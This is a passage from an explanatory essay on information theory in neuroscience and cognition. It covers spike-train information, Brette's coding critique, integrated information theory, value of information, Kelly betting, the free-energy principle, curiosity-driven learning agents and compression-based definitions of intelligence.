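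The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue in a published comment, as summarised by Xie and Alanwar, that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which uses most of the neurons in the brain and spinal cord and accounts for most of the information that passes through a person. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

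Staying upright is a task with a clear criterion of success, and someone who corrects a stumble responds to differences in balance that matter. So the objection meets Zheng and Meister's standard for signal. They discuss unconscious processing mostly as a way information might enter the brain permanently. Their example is an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Edges normally lie at any angle in a 180-degree range, but these kittens saw only about 40 degrees of it. Zheng and Meister calculate that the kittens' visual systems learned log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

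That figure is too low because it measures how many bits the new expectations save on each edge, not how many bits it takes to learn them. By the rule for predictive information, learning two unknown numbers, such as the middle and width of the range, would yield about 20 bits after a million edges. That is still tiny, so their conclusion about this kind of learning still holds.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, interprets the figure of 10 bits per second as the rate of high-level choices. A skilled cuber decides which face to turn perhaps a few times a second. Each turn also takes a great deal of grip, muscle coordination and correction by touch, but these don't count separately because they serve the same choice. Xie and Alanwar reach a similar position and rely on the figure only for language, reading and deliberate choice. This scope seems right. The figure is wrong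 as a limit on the whole nervous system, or at least undefined until someone specifies which movements count.

### What the rate leaves out

Zheng and Meister also use their figure of 10 bits per second to set an upper limit on how much a person can learn. Someone who took in information at that rate for a hundred years, without sleeping, would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. They estimate that describing the strengths of all the connections in a brain would take up to 50,000 gigabytes, so the brain has room for far more than the senses could ever supply. The calculation counts only information from outside, so a mathematician who spends twenty years deriving theorems from a page of axioms adds almost nothing to the total after the first few minutes.

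They also predict that a brain implant would communicate at about 10 bits per second, because they think thought itself is no faster than speech or typing. In their view, people who feel that their inner life is richer than anything they can say are under an illusion. Results from the cube and card tasks support this view, because people in those tasks take in information no faster than they act on it. But both tasks test only what a person can later reproduce. Jiang points out that all the estimates come from behaviour through a natural body, and that experiments have yet to settle whether a faster stream of plans or meanings runs underneath.

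The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *Information and Cognitive Science*, thinks that information theory helped start cognitive science by making it respectable to theorise about something other than matter, energy and behaviour. It then fell out of use in the field because it could not help anyone work out what the mental structures and processes are. She remarks that Shannon was interested in whether a signal reaches a receiver, not in what might happen inside the receiver afterwards.

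A chess player with 30 legal moves transmits at most 4.9 bits by choosing one. If the player thinks for ten minutes, the rate is at most 0.008 bits per second. A spectator who writes the move down in two seconds transmits the same information 300 times as fast.

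## Information in the brain and who receives it

The chess spectator learns which move the player chose but nothing about the ten minutes of thought behind it. Neuroscientists study what goes on inside the head by recording individual nerve cells, or neurons. Most neurons communicate by spikes, brief electrical pulses that are all alike, so they can convey information only by when and how often they fire. Researchers treat the neuron as a noisy channel, with a stimulus as the input and spikes as the output.

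### Measuring the information in spikes

Suppose an experimenter shows a fly stripes that move right or left, 100 times each, and records whether a certain neuron fires in the next few milliseconds.

| Direction of stripes | Spike | No spike | Entropy of the response (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 20 | 0.72 |
| Left | 10 | 90 | 0.47 |
| All trials | 90 | 110 | 0.99 |

Over all the trials, the response has an entropy of 0.99 bits. Part of this is noise, because the neuron does not always respond the same way to the same stimulus. The noise, measured from the repeated trials, is 0.72 bits for one direction and 0.47 for the other, or about 0.60 on average. Subtracting it leaves the mutual information between stimulus and response, about 0.4 bits per trial. This figure depends on the experiment as well as the neuron. If the stripes moved right on only one trial in ten, the same neuron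 would transmit 0.16 bits per trial.

Strong, Koberle and colleagues (1998), in *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, applied the method to H1, a fly neuron that responds to sideways motion and helps control flight. They held a fly still in front of a screen of vertical stripes that jittered at random. They divided the recording into bins of 3 milliseconds, each with or without a spike, so that ten bins made a "word" of ten binary digits. The words had an entropy of 157 bits per second. When the researchers replayed the same movement many times, the responses still varied, with an entropy of about 79 bits per second. The remaining 78 bits per second were information about the stripes' movement, or 1.8 bits per spike.

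The frequencies of long words are hard to measure because a tenth of a second of H1's activity has roughly 200,000 likely patterns, and seeing each one once would take over three hours of recording. Strong and colleagues therefore measured shorter words and extrapolated. They checked the result by calculating a lower limit on the entropy from how often two words picked at random were the same. When they narrowed the bins from 800 milliseconds to 2, the entropy rose about fortyfold, and about half of it was information at every width, so the exact timing of the spikes depended on the stimulus.

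About 2 bits per spike seems to be typical. Zheng and Meister report this figure for neurons from many species, citing a 1999 review by Alexander Borst and Frédéric Theunissen. Strong and colleagues found about the same in three minutes of recordings from a monkey's visual cortex. Neurons in the cortex usually fire only a few times a second, but at 2 bits per spike a single neuron would still transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as Zheng and Meister's estimate for a whole person.

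Estimates that start by assuming a code vary widely. In Sayood's review they range from 3 bits per second for a touch fibre, based on the number of firing rates one can tell apart, to an upper limit of 4,000 for an idealised code that uses the exact intervals between spikes. The method of Strong and colleagues does not require assuming a code, and it can also track disease. *Robust cone-mediated signaling persists late into rod photoreceptor degeneration* used it with 200 repeats of a ten-second stimulus to measure how well the retina's output cells were still signalling. Comparing signalling in this way is useful whether or not the brain uses every bit.

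### Brette's argument

A fly in flight never sees the same second twice, and the cells that receive H1's spikes have no record of the stripes. The neuroscientist Romain Brette made this difference between the experimenter and the animal the basis of a general criticism in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019). One part of it runs as follows:

1. Researchers who say that a neuron's activity is a code for a stimulus, and that the brain decodes it, assume that the activity informs the brain simply because it is lawfully related to the stimulus.
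2. Only someone who can observe both the stimulus and the activity, and who knows how they correspond, can use that relation. The experimenter can.
3. The organism has only the activity. If something else had caused the same activity, the organism could not tell.
4. So the activity does not represent the stimulus for the organism merely by being correlated with it.

An experimenter who sees a spike can use the table to calculate an 8/9 probability that the stripes moved right, but a cell that receives the spike doesn't have the table.

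In *Neural coding* (2019), a reply to his critics, Brette discusses neurons that adapt, firing less and less while a stimulus stays the same. Adaptation can raise the information that a researcher calculates, but only a receiver who knows how the code has changed can benefit. Claiming that the brain gains information this way therefore requires showing that the rest of the brain adjusts accordingly. He also discusses heart cells, which fire faster when an animal runs faster. An experimenter could estimate running speed from their firing, yet hardly anyone would say that they encode it. Two of Brette's critics agreed, because this would not be a "reasonable coding analysis", and he replied that they had not said what makes an analysis reasonable.

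Brette accepts that the eye can be described as a communication system, since the optic nerve is a bottleneck for signals to the brain, but he denies that perception and thought in general consist of messages from the world. On his blog, in *What is computational neuroscience?*, he also allows an exception to the fourth step. Activity could represent a stimulus indirectly if the organism could observe that the activity is lawfully related to something else.

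### Replies to Brette

In *Our understanding of neural codes rests on Shannon's foundations*, one of 27 commentaries the journal published on Brette's article, Gallistel (2019) argues that Shannon's theory requires a set of possible messages and that the structure of the brain determines what they are. Many of these messages are quantities, such as distances and directions, and he argues that nobody can explain how the brain calculates with them without knowing how it encodes them. An animal that navigates by the sun, for example, must subtract the sun's present direction from the course it wants to take. Brette answers that this evidence comes entirely from behaviour, so it shows only that the animal behaves as if it subtracted angles. Something in the animal must vary with the sun's direction, or it would go the wrong way, but this need not be the firing rate that an experimenter finds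 correlated with the sun.

In *Modest and immodest neural codes*, Cao and Rathkopf (2019) argue that Brette's argument works against codes that researchers attribute to neurons but not against codes that neurons learn for themselves. For example, a cell might learn that spikes from one neighbour usually come just before spikes from another, without any access to stripes. Cao and Rathkopf expect such codes to explain only a modest amount.

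Brette also objects that coding implies a one-way chain from stimulus to brain to action, whereas an animal's actions change what it senses next. Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, reply that a loop can be made of one-way steps, and that biologists routinely assign functions to parts of an organism, such as circulating blood to the heart. Brette answers with the example of three gears that all touch one another. Any two would turn together, but all three jam, and someone who studied them only in pairs would not find out why.

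The H1 experiment broke this kind of loop because the immobilised fly could not change what it saw. In flight, the spikes help steer the fly, which changes the motion across its eyes. If evolution has wired the fly to turn the right way when H1 fires, that wiring takes the place of the experimenter's table, and no cell needs access to both the stripes and the spikes. Brette's argument therefore shows that a correlation is not enough to make something information for an animal, but not that the animal must observe both sides of that correlation, as an experimenter does.

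### Changing the spikes

Even if a neuron's information reaches other cells, the animal may not use it. Comparing trials with the same stimulus can provide a clue. In the table, the neuron fired on ten of the hundred trials in which the stripes moved left. If a trained animal reported "right" more often on those ten trials than on the other ninety, its choices would be related to the neuron's errors. But the neuron might only share its errors with other cells that control the choice. To test whether the neuron itself affects the choice, researchers have to change its activity.

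In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome trained monkeys to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. They then passed a weak current into a spot in the visual cortex where the neurons fire most for one direction of motion, and the monkeys reported that direction more often. The monkey recordings from which Strong and colleagues calculated 2 bits per spike also came from motion-sensitive cells in the visual cortex.

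In a 1998 study by Ranulfo Romo and colleagues, monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, one after the other, and reported which was faster. On some trials the researchers replaced the second vibration with pulses of current into the part of the cortex that responds to touch, and the monkeys did almost as well. In 2019 James Marshel and colleagues trained mice to distinguish stripes at two different angles. When they used light to activate a small number of neurons that responded to one of the angles, the mice behaved as if they had seen those stripes.

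These experiments can also test whether timing matters. In 2008 Yang Yang, Anthony Zador and colleagues stimulated two places in the auditory cortex of rats and rewarded the rats for responding to the delay between the two stimulations. The rats could use differences as short as 3 milliseconds, the width of the bins in the fly experiment. This shows that a rat's brain can learn to use such fine timing, but not that it does so when the rat listens to ordinary sounds.

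Brette accepts that neural activity has effects, but he argues that changing one thing while everything else stays the same can be misleading about the whole system. He imagines an office with twelve employees and ten parking spaces. Any one employee who arrives earlier will find a space, so observation and intervention both suggest that arriving early solves the parking shortage. But if everyone arrived earlier, two people would still have nowhere to park.

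The experiments answer Brette's point about information, though he is right that a successful stimulation does not explain how a brain works. Salzman and colleagues used the correlation between dots and spikes to predict which way the monkeys' choices would shift, so something in the monkeys' brains was responding to those spikes as signs of motion. The monkeys had also learned through rewards which reports were correct, and could acquire in this way the correspondence that the experimenter reads from a table.

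### Searle's objection

Brette asks for whom the spikes are information. The philosopher John Searle raised a similar question about consciousness in *Can Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* (The New York Review of Books, January 2013). The essay reviews a book by the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who supports a theory that explains consciousness in terms of information. The blog post *consciousness, information theory, and brain bugs* (2013) quotes Searle's distinction between things like mountains, which exist whatever anyone thinks of them, and things like money, which depend on observers.

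Searle distinguished things that exist even if no observer recognises them, such as mountains and pains, from things that depend on observers, such as money. He put information in the second group, because he thought signals carry information only for someone who interprets them. If he is right, consciousness cannot consist of information, since it would then depend on an outside interpreter, who would have to be conscious already.

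Information in the brain can be "relative to an observer" in two senses. The 0.4 bits depend on an experimenter's choice of stimuli and time window, but once those are fixed, the statistical relation between stripes and spikes would hold even if nobody measured it. What the spikes mean may also depend on an interpreter, and Shannon's theory does not settle what they mean. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure needs no outside interpreter because it counts only the information that a system needs to maintain itself, but they did not offer it as a theory of consciousness.

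### Information from the system's own standpoint

Koch replied to Searle together with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who had proposed integrated information theory in 2004. They did not defend Shannon's measure on this point, because the theory uses a different one, based on how much a system's present state reveals about its own past and future, given how its parts affect one another.

For example, suppose two switches, A and B, are each either 0 or 1, and at every step each copies the other's previous state. If A is now 1 and B is 0, then one step earlier A must have been 0 and B must have been 1. The present state identifies one of four possible past states, which is 2 bits of information. If the connections are cut and each switch receives random digits instead, the present state carries no information about the past, and all 2 bits are lost.

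In a version of the theory that David Balduzzi and Tononi published in 2008, this loss is the integrated information, written Φ. If each switch copied itself instead of the other, the present state would still reveal the past one, but separating the switches would lose nothing and Φ would be zero. For larger systems, they use the cut that loses the least information. Later versions also count effects on the future and measure the difference in other ways. Tononi holds that a system is conscious if its Φ is greater than that of any overlapping system.

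The difference from Shannon's measure is clearest if both switches start at 0. They then stay at 0 forever, so their entropy and the mutual information between their past and present are both zero. But Φ is 2 bits, because the calculation treats all four past states as equally likely, including the three that never occur. Φ depends on what the connections would do from every possible state, not on how often each state occurs or what any receiver expects. Sayood doubts that the theory has much to do with information theory, and leaves it out of his review.

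Tononi's account answers Searle's objection as he stated it, since nobody has to interpret the switches. It also resembles Searle's own view that consciousness comes from the causal powers of the brain rather than the program it runs. A theorist still has to decide what counts as a part and how long a step lasts, though Tononi's rule is to choose whatever makes Φ largest.

The main criticism is that the theory is hard to test. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues pointed out that any network with feedback can be replaced by a larger one without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs over a limited time. Networks without feedback always have a Φ of zero. The two networks would give identical answers to every question about their experience, but according to the theory only one could be conscious. Experiments on consciousness rely on such answers or on other behaviour, so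 they could never show that the theory was right about this pair. Defenders reply that the theory should be judged first on human brains, where it offers an explanation for how people can lose the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, and remain conscious.

The theory also has consequences that many people find hard to believe. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large enough grid of very simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious.

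In 2025 a large collaboration published a test of integrated information theory that the theory's supporters had helped to design. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images. Supporters had predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but the researchers did not find this. They did not measure Φ itself, because nobody can calculate it for a brain. The number of ways to cut a system in two doubles with every part added, and for the 302 neurons of a small worm it is already about 4 × 10⁹⁰.

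## Information, goals and intelligence

By changing an animal's spikes, researchers can test whether the information in them affects its choices. But the number of bits behind a choice is a poor guide to how much it matters to the animal. For example, a driver can learn from one bit whether the bridge ahead is open, while the results of a million coin tosses carry a million bits and don't affect the route.

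### What a bit is worth

Suppose a driver can take a short cut over a bridge that floods half the time. If the bridge is open, the short cut saves $100. If it is flooded, the driver has to turn back, which costs $60. The main road saves nothing and costs nothing. Without more information, the driver should try the short cut, for an average gain of ½ × 100 − ½ × 60 = $20. A driver who could phone someone at the bridge first would take the short cut only when it was open, for an average gain of $50. The phone call is worth the difference, $30. In general,

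value of information = average gain with the information − average gain without it,

where the person makes the best choice available in each case. The call always provides one bit. If every sum were ten times larger, it would be worth $300. If turning back cost nothing, it would be worth nothing, because the driver would try the bridge anyway.

According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, the idea of the value of information goes back at least to Robert Schlaifer in 1959. The engineer Ronald Howard developed it in *Information Value Theory* (1966). He thought that attempts to use Shannon's theory outside communications had largely failed because the theory covers the probabilities of outcomes but not their consequences.

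Howard's main example is a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company's cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 million, and its rivals' lowest bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $2 million. With no further information, the company's best bid is $1.25 million.

| What the company learns before bidding | Average profit | Value of the information |
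|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $281,250 | |
| Its own cost | $291,667 | $10,417 |
| The rivals' lowest bid | $562,500 | $281,250 |
| Both | $583,333 | $302,083 |

Consider a company bidding for a contract without knowing its cost or its rival's bid. To the nearest $10,000, the cost has 100 equally likely values and the rival bid has 200, so a message giving the cost carries 6.6 bits and one giving the rival bid carries 7.6. The second message carries only one more bit but is worth 27 times as much, because the company can use it to decide whether it wins the contract. Since the two quantities are independent, a message giving both carries the sum of their bits, but it is worth about $10,000 more than the sum of their separate values. The value per bit therefore varies even within one decision.

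In a sequel, Howard pointed out that a company knowing only the rival bid has a one-in-sixteen chance of losing money, because it may win the job with a bid below what the job turns out to cost. A company that bids $1.25 million without any information can't lose money. Someone who dislikes risk might therefore pay less to learn the rival bid than the amount in the table.

### A gambler with a private wire

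In one kind of decision, the number of bits in a message matches its value. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who learns the results of baseball games over a private wire in time to bet on them. The teams are evenly matched, so a winning bet doubles the stake. If the wire is always right, it carries one bit per game, and the gambler doubles the money with every game by betting all of it.

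Suppose instead that the wire is wrong one time in ten. Betting everything still gives the highest average return, 1.8 times the stake per game, but that average comes from rare unbroken winning runs. The chance of still having any money after 100 games is about one in 38,000. A gambler who always bets a fraction f of the money multiplies it by 1 + f nine times in ten and by 1 − f otherwise. Over many games, the base-2 logarithm of the money grows at an average rate of

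G = 0.9 log₂(1 + f) + 0.1 log₂(1 − f)

per game. This is largest at f = 0.8, where G is 0.53, and the money grows about 1.44-fold per game. The mutual information between the wire's report and the result is 1 − 0.47, which is also 0.53 bits.

Kelly proved that, at fair odds and for any number of outcomes, the highest average number of doublings per bet that a gambler can achieve equals the mutual information between the tip and the result. Fair odds pay 1/p dollars for each dollar bet on an outcome of probability p. The gambler achieves this rate by dividing all the money among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities given the tip. Suppose the tip raises the probability of the eventual winner from 1/8 to 1/2. The gambler then bets half the money on the winner, which pays $8 for each dollar, so the money quadruples. It has doubled twice, and the surprisal of the result has fallen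 by two bits, from 3 to 1. The mutual information is the average of this fall over all tips and results.

If the odds are unfair but the track takes no cut, the gambler should still ignore the odds and bet in proportion to the probabilities. The tip adds the same amount to the growth rate as before. If the track does take a cut, the formulas no longer have this simple interpretation.

The result also depends on reinvesting the winnings. Kelly considered a gambler whose wife lets him bet only one dollar a week. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average return. A perfect wire earns him a dollar a week, and the faulty one earns 80 cents on average, although it carries only 0.53 bits. Kelly stressed that the logarithm appears because repeated gains multiply, so their logarithms add, and not because of how much the gambler values money. Most decisions are not like this.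 The driver can't divide the journey between two roads, and saving $100 today does not multiply what the next journey saves.

### The dark room

Even if bits do not measure what an organism gains, surprisal might still describe what it aims at. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed, as the free-energy principle, that all living things act to keep their average surprisal low. An organism can't easily calculate surprisal, so Friston uses a quantity that is never smaller:

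free energy = log₂ [1/p(s)] + D.

Here s is what the organism senses and p(s) is its probability under the organism's model. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the organism's actual beliefs about what caused s from the beliefs that Bayes' theorem would give. The organism can lower its free energy by improving its beliefs, which reduces D, or by acting to change what it senses.

If animals sought only predictable input, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this objection as a conversation in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Friston replies that the relevant quantity is the average surprisal of the input under the animal's model, not the entropy of the input. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1/1,024 at any moment and divides the rest equally among sixteen lit scenes. The input in a dark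 room has zero entropy, but each moment there has a surprisal of 10 bits, compared with about 4 bits in any lit scene. Animals that evolved in caves have models in which darkness is likely, and they do stay in the dark.

Christopher Thornton, an information theorist, answers that this makes the principle true by definition, because any behaviour is unsurprising under some model. Friston accepts the tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection, where the fittest organisms are those that survive. He says the principle describes living things and is not a method for making them.

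A short calculation supports Thornton. If an animal gains u(s) from a situation s, and its model gives each situation the probability 2^u(s)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, then the surprisal of s is log₂ Z − u(s). An animal that avoids surprisal under this model makes the same choices as one that seeks u. The principle can therefore describe any goal, but it does not predict which goals an animal will have. Cotterell made a similar objection to surprisal theory, that suitable probabilities can fit any pattern of reading difficulty.

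Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the objection, pointing out that people dance, read poetry and ride rollercoasters, and sometimes seek surprise for its own sake. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied in *Controlled Optimism* that organisms hold some predictions with great confidence. Some of these, such as predictions about the body's internal state, are innate, and others come from habit or other people. A hungry animal that confidently predicts a full stomach can reduce its prediction error by eating. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argued instead, in *Curious Inferences*, that keeping prediction error low in the long run requires exploring now.

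Both replies explain why an animal would leave the room. But an ordinary belief adjusts to evidence, so a starving animal should come to expect hunger. A prediction of food that persists through any amount of hunger is really a goal. The argument about exploration fits a rat exploring new territory better than a person riding the same rollercoaster for the tenth time. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* adds that "optimism" is the wrong word, because an animal that seeks out dark rooms is just as confident that it will be in one.

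### The noisy television

An agent that seeks surprise has the opposite problem. Programmers have built such agents for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward, such as points in a game. If rewards are rare, a program that acts at random may never find one, so programmers often add an artificial reward for curiosity.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained programs with curiosity as the only reward in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. A network learned to predict features of the next screen from the current screen and the program's action, and the reward was the surprisal of what then appeared. The better of two versions outscored random play in 75% of 48 Atari games without access to the score. In Super Mario Bros., a program discovered 11 levels. The programs learned to avoid dying because death sent them back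 to the start of the game, which they could already predict. The researchers suggest that surprise worked so well because game designers put new sights where they want players to go.

The researchers then built a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last. Programs without curiosity never found the reward, while curious ones usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, although some programs still succeeded after much longer training. Even a perfect model of the television leaves an average surprisal equal to the entropy of the channels, so a program rewarded for surprisal continues to be rewarded for watching.

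Television snow has high Shannon information but teaches a viewer almost nothing. Baldi solved this problem by measuring how much a message changes the receiver's beliefs instead of how improbable the message is. Computer scientists reached a similar solution independently. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber noticed the problem in 1991 and proposed rewarding a program when its prediction errors shrink over time. Another approach is to have the program predict only the features of the screen that its actions can affect. This works for a television in the background but fails if the program can change the channel.

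Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, developed Schmidhuber's idea with two networks. One predicts the next screen, and the other predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is that expected error minus the actual error. Random channels are no easier to predict after an update than before, so the reward for watching them is close to zero. The researchers proved that, for a simple form of noise, the reward is zero exactly when the program's beliefs about how its world works have not changed. In noisy mazes and Atari games, their program explored more and scored higher than earlier methods.

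The problem persists in other methods. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports that a program rewarded for novelty spent two to four times as long in a room with a noisy television as one learning to reach a specified goal. The novelty-seeking program kept returning to the room even after it had found the goal. But the television reduced the two programs' success rates by similar amounts, about 11% and 8%, so in this test the novelty-seeking program mainly lost time.

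Television static has high Shannon information because each frame is unpredictable, but a viewer learns almost nothing from it. Measuring learning by belief change avoids this problem, though belief change is still a poor substitute for a goal. Memorising a telephone directory changes a reader's beliefs with every line, and very few of those changes will affect any decision the reader makes.

### Compression as intelligence

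Knowledge that is useless now may be useful later, so how well someone predicts everything might be a measure of their intelligence. Prediction and compression are nearly the same task. A method called arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor whose output is at most about two bits longer than the text's total surprisal.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter argues that compressing human writing as far as possible requires much of the knowledge that went into it. A predictor that encodes facts about geography needs almost no bits for the last word of "The capital of France is Paris", and one that can add needs almost none for the answer to a sum. In 2006 Hutter founded a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia, in which the size of the decompression program counts towards the total. The extract is now a billion bytes long, and in 2024 a winning entry reduced it to about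 111 million bytes, or 0.89 bits per byte, which is close to Shannon's estimate for English.

In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues showed that language models are good general compressors. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, was trained mostly on text, yet it compressed recorded speech to 16.4% of its original size, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a standard audio format. The 16.4% doesn't count the model itself, which takes up about 140 billion bytes and would not qualify for Hutter's prize. In 2024 Yuzhen Huang and colleagues measured how well about thirty language models compressed recent text, and compared the results with the models' average scores on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. The correlation between compressed length and score was about −0.95, so models that compressed text better almost always scored higher.

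That correlation may have a common cause, since larger models with more training improve at both. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu provided more direct evidence in 2025 by testing a small network on ARC puzzles, which show a few pairs of coloured grids and ask for the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. The network had no earlier training and was trained only to find a short description of the puzzle in front of it. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC's first version. Larger systems had already scored much higher, and the network's design included some helpful assumptions, such as that colours are interchangeable. Still, compression alone found rules that the network had not encountered before.

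In 2026 Zenil and colleagues tested how closely language models approximate Solomonoff induction, the ideal compressor. It averages the predictions of all programs that fit the data so far, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The researchers gave 26 versions of published models streams of digits generated by short programs, and compared the models with a simple rule that predicts each digit from how often it has already occurred. A mixture of predictors that gives this rule a tenth of its weight never needs more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits more than the rule to encode a stream, because it gives every stream at least a tenth of the probability that the rule does. After 24 digits, the best language model needed 4.5 bits more than the rule and the median model 36.5. Neither size nor later training clearly brought the models closer to the ideal. The models therefore approximate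 Solomonoff induction poorly, but this has little bearing on whether models that compress text better also answer questions better.

One weakness of defining intelligence as compression is that every bit counts the same. Predicting commas better might save a thousandth of a bit per character on Hutter's extract, or a million bits in total, while solving a hard problem whose answer appears once in the text might save ten bits. Further training can also make a model more useful without improving its compression, and Huang and colleagues tested models without such training.

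### Reward and skill

Hutter's own theory of intelligence needs more than compression. In 2007 he and Shane Legg defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, up to a maximum of 1. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The best possible agent uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its actions, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Compression provides the predictions, but a perfect predictor that never acted would get only the rewards that come without acting.

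Nobody can calculate this sum, since it has infinitely many terms and Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. The ranking of agents also depends on the choice of universal computer, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice can make even the theoretically best agent perform poorly.

In 2019 François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, objected to measuring intelligence by performance alone, because a developer can raise performance with built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. If two players reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition unless it began with more relevant knowledge. Chollet used algorithmic information theory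 to express the amounts of knowledge and experience, so a learner that needs fewer bits of information to acquire a skill scores higher.

*Information is not enough*, a 2022 workshop abstract, argues that information is a resource or a constraint but not a theory of intelligence. It credits the recent revival of information theory in cognitive science partly to rate-distortion theory, which specifies separately how much each error matters. Howard's bidder and the agents in Legg and Hutter's definition also use information to pursue profits or rewards specified independently of the probabilities.

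### Intelligence as a physical quantity

Two proposals from 2026 try to define intelligence in terms of physics. Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, starts with futures that would rarely happen by themselves but are valid, meaning that they satisfy the requirements of the domain. If δ is the probability that one of these futures would happen without the system's influence, and P is the probability with it, the system's intelligence is its "lift",

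(P − δ)/δ.

If an animal wandering at random would leave a maze within a minute once in a thousand tries, and a trained animal does so half the time, the lift is 499 (the trained animal's success rate divided by the random rate, minus one). Noise has no lift because it produces improbable outcomes without making the valid ones more common.

Chattopadhyay proves that a system can achieve a high lift only if it accurately simulates the rare valid futures internally. But the proof assumes that the system never raises the probability of a valid future missing from its simulation, which is close to assuming the conclusion. A rubber stamp reading "the ship is sinking" prints a valid sentence that random typing on 27 keys would produce about once in 10²⁷ attempts. Its lift over random typing is very large, although it simulates nothing. Chattopadhyay also defines the potential lift within a system's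 simulation. This measure excludes the stamp, but calculating it requires knowing what the system simulates.

The word "valid" introduces the goal. For text, Chattopadhyay says that validity may include grammar, coherence, factual consistency and relevance to the task. A judge who can recognise all of these can already do most of what assessing the text requires.

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the goal-directed work a system produces for each nat of information it processes irreversibly. He extends Landauer's bound from heat to other conserved quantities, which sets a physical minimum on the resources the processing requires. The work includes everything the system's actions set off, minus what would have happened anyway. This measure could be fair for comparing two machines that do the same job, but it gives strange results across different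 situations. An operator who presses a button that opens a dam sets off a vast amount of work with very little information, while the same operator pressing a disconnected button sets off no work.

Fagan uses a mathematical projection to pick out the part of the work that serves a goal, and someone has to choose the goal before calculating the projection. In chess, moving a piece to a winning square takes no more energy than moving it to a losing one, so the difference between the two moves has to come from the rules of the game.
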